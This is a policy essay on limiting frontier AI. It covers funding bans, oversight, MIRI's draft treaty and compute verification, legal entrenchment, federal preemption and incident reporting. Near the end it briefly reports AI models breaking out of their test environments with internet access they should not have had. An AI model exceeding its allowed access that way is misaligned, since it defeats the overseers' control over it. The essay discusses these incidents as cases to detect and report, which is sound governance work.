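A legislature's strongest tool is its control over spending. In 1973 Congress cut off funds for American combat in Indochina from 15 August, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. But in the 1980s, after Congress barred intelligence agencies from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, White House staff secretly funded them with private donations and profits from arms sales to Iran. AI is closer to the second case, because an agency that already has a model can put it to a forbidden use at little extra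 cost, whereas a bombing campaign is expensive and hard to hide. A ban on funds would therefore also have to require the agency to record how it uses the model.

Someone outside the agency then has to read those records. Federal departments have inspectors general for such work, but in January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. An inspector who reported to Congress, and whom the president could not remove, would be a better check on the president's departments.

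To check secret programmes, judges need to see the evidence and hear from someone arguing against the government. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records after hearing only the government's side. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the court's orders in 2013. An ordinary appeals court then heard both sides and ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme. Congress responded by letting the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases.

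A two-person rule is a preventive safeguard. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, which protects against a rogue officer. The rule doesn't protect against a reckless president, because the president alone can order the launch and both officers are supposed to obey.

A rule requiring two officials to approve each sensitive use of AI would offer less protection if their decisions were not independent. If each official wrongly approves one improper request in ten, and they judge independently, both approve only 1 percent of improper requests. If the second official copies the first one's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, the figure rises to 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5 percent. If both follow the same superior's orders, requiring the second approval adds almost no protection.

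The second person should therefore come from outside the chain of command. Britain already requires this for its most intrusive surveillance warrants, which a minister signs and a senior judge must approve before they take effect, except in urgent cases. Congress could require the same before an agency uses AI to search data on large numbers of Americans, where a day's delay would rarely matter. A weapon that has seconds to stop an incoming missile cannot wait for outside approval each time it fires, so the outsider would have to approve where, when and against what it may fire before the military puts it into service.

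## International limits and how they could be verified

A country that blocks a frontier model cannot stop another country from allowing a similar one. Its developers may also leave, since a company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell access in a third. If the weights are open, people in the country with the ban can download them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, some other developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

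To prevent this, a treaty needs a threshold that applies in every member country, a way for members to check one another's compliance, a response to violations, and a reason for other countries to join. As of December 2026, no treaty obliges any country or company to withhold a frontier model.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's draft is much more detailed, but no government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

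The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, with a technical body under it. The two countries would be the council's only members at first, and it could act only by consensus. The rules for a new model would depend on its training compute.

| Training compute | Rule | A model of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Small research models |
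| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, plus written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site | GPT-3, from 2020 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption | DeepSeek-V3, from 2024 |

The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold. The draft sets it this low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because training methods may improve. A separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of existing models. The draft would limit deployment mainly by preventing companies from training new models, and they could keep running existing ones, including today's chatbots.

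To make secret training difficult, the draft also limits the hardware that anyone can use without supervision. Any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. In training, 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

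Each government would have 120 days to register its clusters, including the chips' locations and serial numbers, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. The body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members normally couldn't sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

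Under MIRI's draft, a member that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries rely on their own satellites and intelligence agencies, and by offering whistleblowers asylum.

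The limits on research are the most intrusive part of the draft. It would control or prohibit work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a new idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would also be open to legal challenge as a prior restraint on speech.

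A violator would normally face trade restrictions, frozen assets or visa bans first. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb its data centres, even if the violator had never joined. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. On paper, a government could therefore be attacked for training a large translation model, although the attacker would have to show that force was necessary and proportionate. The council would review the attack only afterward and by consensus, so the two most powerful members could veto any finding against themselves.

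### Certifying regulators instead

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a less restrictive design, in which an international organisation sets standards, helps countries adopt them and may monitor whether they comply. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

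Such an organisation could certify national regulators. Each country would decide which models to allow, while international auditors would check that its regulator had adequate laws, staff and powers. Other countries would admit its AI services only if its regulator was certified.

Aviation has a similar system. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's regulator did not meet International Civil Aviation Organization standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

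| | MIRI's draft | Certified regulators |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and some research | Whatever the standard covers, including release |
| Who approves a model | US and Chinese inspectors | The national regulator |
| Response to violations | Sanctions, then force | Loss of market access |
| Reason to join | Access to chips | Access to customers |
| Main weakness | Either power can block action | A secret project has no customers to lose |

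Certification would be much easier to start, because a few large markets could begin without the rest of the world. It would work reasonably well for commercial products but would do little about military projects or internal deployment. A country could also pass its audit with a good law that it didn't enforce against a company it favoured.

### Checking compliance step by step

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical tools for verification were not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres could often replace them.

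1. **Find the data centres.** An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can see the power lines and waste heat of such a site. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

2. **Count the chips.** Inspectors would compare the chips at each site with manufacturers' sales records. This is practical because one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Smuggling is the main problem. By the draft's estimate, smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025.

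3. **Check what the chips compute.** The operator would keep a log of the chips' work, and inspectors would rerun random samples. If 5 percent of the log were false, 60 samples would have a 1 − 0.95^60, or 95 percent, chance of including at least one false entry. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training usually needs much faster ones than running a finished model. This works less well for reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into generating practice answers on chips that hardly need to communicate.

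4. **Inspect the site.** People would check that the chips, cables and cameras matched the records. The draft would require chips to be switched off if inspectors could not verify their use.

5. **Protect secrets.** The operator could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each piece of work, which reveals nothing about the content but would expose later changes. Inspectors would then rerun the samples on a secure computer at the site and leave with only a pass or a fail. Both governments would have to trust that computer. MIRI's draft bars inspectors from removing data, but the technical body must share everything it learns with the United States and China. Companies in other countries would have good reason to object.

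| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sites | Satellites, power records, intelligence agencies | A reliable way to find small sites |
| Counting chips | Sales records | An international register |
| Checking computation | Small research prototypes for checking training | A system tested against a hostile state |
| Inspection | Methods from arms control | Legal access to data centres |
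| Protecting secrets | Digital fingerprints | A computer that rival states both trust |

Chips could eventually do some of this themselves by reporting their location or blocking unauthorised work. The draft cites a 2024 estimate that versions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and it reports no known significant progress since then.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers. If each layer independently had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 88 percent (1 − 0.7^6). The chance would be lower if a government could defeat several layers at once, for example by controlling the building and everyone who worked there.

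### The shrinking data centre

Better training methods make all of this harder every year. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, and that number falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. The table shows how large a secret site would have to be to train such a model in 100 days.

| Years from now | Compute needed | H100s needed | Power for the chips |
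|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,600 | 8 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,900 | 2.7 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 0.9 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 430 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 48 | 0.03 megawatts |

Intelligence agencies could probably find the first site, but the last would fit in a small room. If AI doubled the pace of research, the same decline would take two and a half years. Because of this decline, a treaty that limited only chips would gradually stop working, which is the best argument for restricting research despite the loss of scientific freedom.

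The draft's focus on training is also outdated. It concentrates on training because the models of 2025 didn't seem able to speed up AI research much, but it says that once models could substantially automate that research, an agreement would have to control their use as well. METR found that Anthropic's July models may already have doubled the pace of progress, so inspectors would need to know what the models were working on. That is much more intrusive than checking whether chips are training a new model.

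### Lessons from nuclear and ozone agreements

In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium elsewhere. The full programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. An AI treaty would need such access from the start, because a register of chips would include only those that governments declare.

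The comparison with nuclear material fails because there is no known minimum amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model. The IAEA's benchmark for a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and physics keeps the amount needed from falling much.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, suggests a way to get countries to join an agreement. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Every UN member eventually joined. MIRI's draft uses access to chips in the same way, and this could work as long as a few countries control the supply. China's growing chip industry makes that less certain.

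But the ozone agreement was easier to accept than a limit on frontier AI would be, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products. An AI company that had to give up its next frontier model would have no substitute to sell.

### What governments have agreed so far

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a voluntary declaration by governments and companies. In the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, but the text doesn't specify when they must do so. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in countries without such standards.

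The Dutch government's list of signatories to the declaration has nine countries and nine companies. Canada's has six countries and ten companies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

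In September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had gone somewhat further. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) urges UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, though crossing one would create no duty to stop.

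In a speech in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres cannot impose these measures himself. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

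The United States and China have agreed mainly to talk. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that at their September summit they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

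Domestically, the United States relies on voluntary review and China on its filing system. Neither has accepted an international limit on its companies' models. MIRI's plan is to reach its treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and communication channels, which is roughly where diplomacy is now. Limits on training come later.

### Would the great powers cheat?

Great powers have cheated on arms agreements. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had inspections until 2001, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The United States later accused Russia of starting to test a banned missile in 2008, and left the treaty in 2019. These cases are a strong argument against an AI treaty without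 inspections, but a weaker one against a treaty that keeps them.

Fear of the technology could also make cheating less attractive. Suppose a government values a successful secret project at 100 and getting caught at −50. If q is the chance of getting caught, cheating is worthwhile when 100(1 − q) is greater than 50q, so inspectors need at least a two-thirds chance of detecting cheating to deter it.

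Now suppose the government also sees a 30 percent chance that its secret project would end in a disaster, with a loss of 200. An undetected project is then worth only 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, and a 17 percent chance of getting caught is enough to deter the government. If it puts the chance of disaster above one in three, it has no reason to cheat even without any monitoring.

The argument from mutual fear therefore works only if both governments fear the technology itself. If Washington or Beijing mostly fears that the other will develop it first, that fear becomes a reason to cheat. The July petition from AI companies' staff for a way to slow development drew more than 1,100 signatures (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Neither government has shown that level of concern, and each would also have to believe that the other was sincere.

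Inspectors must also detect violations quickly. With 100,000 H100s, a government could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. If inspectors discovered the violation a year later, the other side would have grounds for complaint but would already have a less capable model.

A narrower agreement is more realistic for now. The United States and China could notify each other of their largest training runs and admit inspectors to their largest data centres, where existing verification methods work best. They could then agree that neither side will release a model from those sites until agreed tests are complete. This would not catch small secret projects, and the two governments would have to keep lowering the size threshold as training methods improved. But it would give them some experience of checking each other before they had to rely on such checks for a more ambitious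 agreement.

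## Entrenchment, repeal and preemption

Limits on AI have not lasted long so far. Biden's 2023 executive order, Anthropic's pledge to pause and New York's bar on unreasonably dangerous models each lasted less than three years.

A legislature that expects pressure to repeal or weaken a limit can entrench it, making it harder to change than an ordinary rule. But Congress can also use preemption to stop states from imposing their own limits, and that rule can be as hard to undo as an entrenched limit.

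### Tools for making a limit last

The table lists the main tools, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What it takes to end or loosen the limit |
|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Nothing; the limit expires unless a majority renews it |
| Independent agency | New appointments, or a new statute |
| Asymmetric amendment rule | More votes than it takes to tighten the limit |
| Supermajority clause in a company's charter | A large majority of shareholders |
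| Treaty | Withdrawal, usually after a period of notice |
| Constitutional provision | In the US, two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states |

A sunset clause weakens a limit because opponents only have to prevent a vote to renew it. The US ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" ended this way in 2004, ten years after it began. Sponsors accept sunsets because a temporary limit is easier to pass.

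Under Delaware law, if a company's charter requires a two-thirds vote for some action, shareholders need the same two-thirds to remove that requirement. But the state can change the law that governs the company. In 2020, Delaware's legislature cut the vote needed to turn a public benefit corporation into an ordinary one from two-thirds to a simple majority.

Political support can make a law hard to repeal even without formal obstacles. Congress could abolish Social Security by ordinary legislation, but this would be politically difficult because tens of millions of voters depend on it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish this functional entrenchment from formal entrenchment. A limit on AI has fewer natural defenders, because people can't tell whether a blocked model would have killed them. Its most reliable supporters may be the auditors employed under it and the companies that already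 comply and want their rivals to do the same.

### A threshold that is easier to tighten than to loosen

Suppose a legislature of 100 members bars the release of any model that raises novices' scores on a test of weapons-related skills by more than 20 points. A simple majority of 51 can lower that threshold, but raising it takes 67 votes.

The rule works well against a temporary majority. If a lobbying campaign wins 58 votes to raise the threshold to 40 points, the threshold stays the same, but 51 members can lower it the same day if evidence shows that even 15 points is dangerous.

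Now suppose new research shows that the threshold was too low, because novices can't do serious damage until a model raises their scores by 40 points. Sixty members accept the research, but changing the threshold takes 67 votes. If the old threshold blocks five harmless models a year, each worth $1 billion to the public, the delay costs $5 billion a year. If elections come every two years and each has a 30 percent chance of producing 67 votes, the expected wait is 2/0.3, or about 6.7 years, at a cost of about $33 billion.

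The rule also turns good-faith errors into a downward bias. Suppose the right threshold is 40, but each new legislature estimates it at either 30 or 50, with equal probability, and votes for its estimate. If a simple majority could move the threshold either way, the threshold would average 40. Under the asymmetric rule, it drops to 30 after the first low estimate and stays there until two-thirds agree to raise it. The chance of at least one low estimate in three elections is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5 percent.

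By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. Raising them would exempt more developers. The official would review the thresholds at least every two years, but only Congress could lower the compute threshold, which would need to come down as training methods improve.

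### Can a legislature bind its successors?

If the two-thirds requirement in the example is in an ordinary American statute, 51 members can repeal it and then raise the threshold with the same 51 votes. Courts would let them, because of a long-standing principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors" (quoted in Posner and Vermeule, 2002, *Legislative Entrenchment*).

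Posner and Vermeule argued that courts should abandon the principle that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They found no good basis for it in the Constitution, and they pointed out that legislatures routinely constrain later ones by selling land, running up debt or signing long contracts. They saw no reason to treat a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal differently.

*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) replies in defence of the traditional rule. The best argument for the rule is that without it, 51 members could pass a law that takes 67 to repeal, so whichever party won first could lock in its programme. A constitutional amendment doesn't have this problem, since adopting one takes as much agreement as repealing it. Contracts are also a poor comparison, because a later Congress can usually break them if it pays compensation. In *United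 States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for changing banking rules it had promised to certain savings banks, but the new rules stood.

The defenders seem right about a release threshold, because a narrow majority that knows little about AI should not be able to bind a better-informed one ten years later. Their argument is weaker against a clause that requires a two-thirds vote to change and itself passed with two-thirds of the vote.

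Two lawful routes come close to the same result. One is the Senate's requirement of 60 votes to end debate on most bills, which lets 41 senators block the repeal of almost any statute. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) notes that this is only one of many chamber rules that can stop a majority. But a majority of senators can get around the 60-vote rule, as they did for nominations in 2013 and 2017.

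The other route is a ballot initiative. California's legislature can amend a voter-passed law only if the initiative allows it. The state's 2020 privacy initiative lets a simple majority of legislators make changes that further its purpose, so weakening it takes another public vote. An initiative on AI releases could include the same clause, and the result would be very close to the rule in the example.

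### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Central banks are the standard example of a government limiting its own future choices. A government that promises low inflation is tempted to break the promise before an election, because low interest rates raise employment before they raise prices. Workers and lenders expect this and demand higher wages and interest rates, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The promise becomes believable if interest rates are set by officials whom politicians can't easily fire. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. Independence may not explain all of the difference in inflation, since voters who hate inflation are also more likely to want an independent bank.

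A government that has promised to block dangerous models faces a similar temptation when a popular model is ready and a rival is about to release one. But a central bank can compare inflation with its target every month and reverse a bad decision at its next meeting. An AI regulator would be trying to prevent disasters that might never have happened without it, so voters could hardly tell whether its officials were doing well. That makes the officials' independence harder to justify.

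In the United States, Congress can no longer provide most of that independence. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop the president from firing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power at will (Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*). The president had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities (quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). The same day, the Court preserved the Federal Reserve's independence in *Trump v. Cook* (DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026)).

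An AI regulator probably couldn't claim the Federal Reserve's exception to the president's power to fire officials. Blocking a product is an executive act, and in a 2025 order the Supreme Court described the Federal Reserve as "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". A fixed term would now limit how long a licensing official could serve, but it wouldn't stop a president from firing the official sooner.

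Congress can still require published reasons and evidence, and courts can overturn orders that lack them. Congress can also leave the final decision to life-tenured judges, as Anthropic's October draft would. It can protect a body that investigates and reports to Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, although that body could not block a release itself.

These remaining safeguards mostly protect companies from a rash order. They protect the public much less if a president tells the regulator to do nothing, because courts since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Under Secretary about a stop order but could ignore the advice.

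### The December 2025 order against state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. It told agencies to look into withholding some federal grants, including part of a broadband programme, from states with such laws. The order also asked for a proposal for national legislation.

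An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a regulation authorised by statute can do that. SB 53 is still in force, and Illinois enacted a stricter law nearly seven months after the order. The threat of lawsuits and lost grants may still have had some effect. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Colorado has since replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination, which the order had singled out, with a more business-friendly one. But businesses had also lobbied for that change, so the order may not have been the reason.

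### Trading state laws for federal audits

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, it offered the states' supporters audits of large developers every six months by federally licensed auditors and $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. CAISI's authority would also end after three years. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that no federal agency would get a veto over releases.

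The draft defined "development" to include a developer's decision, before deployment, on whether a model meets safety thresholds, so a state could not have set its own release threshold. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded, so the freeze would also cover laws that have little to do with catastrophe, such as Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

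According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the sponsors drew July's FRONTIER Act from this broader draft. Neither text is law.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |
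| Federal power to block a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Status | Discussion draft | In committee |

The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). The Act would also forbid states from requiring outside approval before a release, which rules out a state licence. A bar on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, might survive because it is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reports. A developer would answer that enforcing such a bar requires an outside assessment of the model.

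The missing end date is a serious drawback because 41 senators can usually block a new act of Congress. Supporters would need such an act to extend preemption that expires after three years, whereas opponents would need one to end permanent preemption. Even a three-year freeze would span a great deal of change in AI, since the best public model three years before the June draft was GPT-4.

The FRONTIER Act would restrict federal officials too. The executive branch, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. This would have ruled out the June export-control order if officials had justified it by such a risk, though they could have cited another reason, such as diversion to a foreign military.

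Stan reports that the Senate bill that stalled in September would also have overridden state laws. Every major federal proposal to block models this year has therefore involved some argument about preemption.

### One national rule or fifty?

One argument for a national rule is that developers build a model once and sell it everywhere. The White House says that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Federal agencies also have far more staff and experience in writing technical rules than states do. Bullock doubts that Illinois can run a demanding audit programme for out-of-state companies, and notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework.

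The states have an advantage because they have already acted. California required disclosure, Illinois added audits, and the federal draft takes some provisions almost word for word from California's. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling", Roll Call reports. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it could lock in the rules of 2026 while the risks keep growing. He would accept a trade in which Congress preempted only the state laws that it replaced with federal rules.

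Suppose each of the 50 states has a 5 percent chance of passing a strict limit that Congress would not pass. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent, and a developer that doesn't want to make a separate version for that state will follow its rule everywhere. One state can therefore protect the whole country from a danger that Congress missed, which is an argument against federal preemption, but it can also spread a mistaken limit nationwide, which is an argument for preemption. Narrow preemption is the better choice because it leaves states free to act on dangers that Congress hasn't dealt with.

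### State power over interstate commerce

Until Congress acts, opponents of a state law can challenge it under the Constitution's Commerce Clause. The clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long held that it also limits what states can do on their own. A state may not favour its own businesses, and under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), even a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

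Whether a state law survives a court challenge can depend on whether a federal statute preempts it, as two Supreme Court cases about pigs show. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court held that California could not ban slaughterhouses from selling meat from pigs too weak to walk, because a federal meat inspection law expressly preempted the ban. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all of that pork came from other states, but no federal law preempted the ban.

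SB 53 looks more like the second case. It treats developers alike wherever they are based, and publishing documents costs them little compared with their revenue. A state ban on releasing a model would be easier to attack, because the losses could be much larger and fall mostly outside the state. Even then, a judge would have to weigh those losses against the safety of the state's residents, and several justices in *Ross* doubted that courts can make such comparisons. The interstate nature of AI is a weak reason for judges to strike down state laws before Congress passes a law of its own, though it is a good reason for Congress to pass one.

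### How hard should a limit be to change?

*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) describes a trade-off in which entrenchment makes law more stable and predictable but frustrates later majorities. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile for an AI limit depends on why a later majority would want to loosen it.

Suppose a two-thirds rule stops a simple majority from repealing a limit. If the majority is bowing to pressure, blocking the repeal prevents $20 billion in expected harm. If it is following good evidence, blocking the repeal loses $5 billion in benefits. The rule is worthwhile when 20p > 5(1 − p), where p is the probability that the majority is bowing to pressure, so p must be above 20 percent. This low threshold favours entrenching limits on the gravest risks. But the $5 billion loss grows with each year that a mistaken limit stays in place, and in a young science more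 majorities will be following good evidence, which lowers p.

Entrenchment can also help the lobbyists it was meant to defeat. If a threshold blocks new competitors but exempts a company's older models, that company would normally need 50 of the 100 votes to prevent a change, but only 34 under the two-thirds rule.

A review date is often better than a sunset clause or a supermajority requirement. It forces the legislature to look at the evidence, but the limit stays in force unless legislators agree to change it. This suits numbers that will soon be out of date, such as a compute threshold.

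An evidence trigger can correct a specific error faster. In the example, the law could let a simple majority raise the threshold to 40 if nobody completed a dangerous task with the help of a model at that level in two independent studies of 300 novices each. If one novice in 100 could do it, the chance of no successes among the 600 would be 0.99^600, or about 0.2 percent. A lobbying campaign could not easily produce such a result unless the companies chose who ran the studies. Triggers work badly when nobody knows what to measure, as Anthropic found with its early capability levels.

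A race with a rival country calls for a different exception. A simple majority could suspend the limit for 90 days, after which the limit would automatically return unless two-thirds voted to extend the suspension.

The provisions most worth entrenching are those that don't depend on the current state of the science, such as the independence of the testers, the duty to publish results, and a ban on changing a threshold for a model that has already failed it. The thresholds should be easier to raise or lower.

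## Detection, penalties and the ability to stop a model

Even a limit that nobody can repeal has to be enforced. Someone has to notice a breach, prove it, penalize the company and, if the model is dangerous, stop the model. Each step that can fail lowers the chance of a penalty. If officials notice 70 percent of breaches and can prove 70 percent of those, a company that breaks the rule has only about a 49 percent chance of being penalized.

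### Who notices a breach?

Officials depend mostly on companies to report safety incidents. Companies must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline in all three states is 24 hours. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm.

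The proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days for reporting, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The act would cover dangerous capabilities and security breaches as well as safety incidents, so it would probably have applied to this summer's break-ins during tests.

A company can't report an incident it has missed, and Anthropic took seven months to find its January break-in. Harsh penalties for reported incidents can also discourage a company from looking for them. American aviation deals with this by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. The three state laws have no equivalent scheme.

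Audits depend less on the company's candour. Illinois will require them from 2028, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verifiers. Under the Illinois law, the auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, but the developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets but somewhat weaken the audit, since contradictions between long documents are hard to spot without notes.

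Employees may be the only people who see a breach as it happens. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Illinois's law does the same from January, but New York's act has no such protection. In California, an employee who is dismissed, for example, must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A California judge can also grant an injunction against retaliation that stays in effect during an appeal.

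These protections are strong but narrow. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who came across falsified test results would have to rely on older, more general whistleblower laws. California's legislature also removed contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly. That was a mistake, because outside firms help run safety tests. Lieu's office says that in the Anthropic incidents, a third-party vendor gave the models internet access they should not have had. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, and it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

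### Checks on cloud customers

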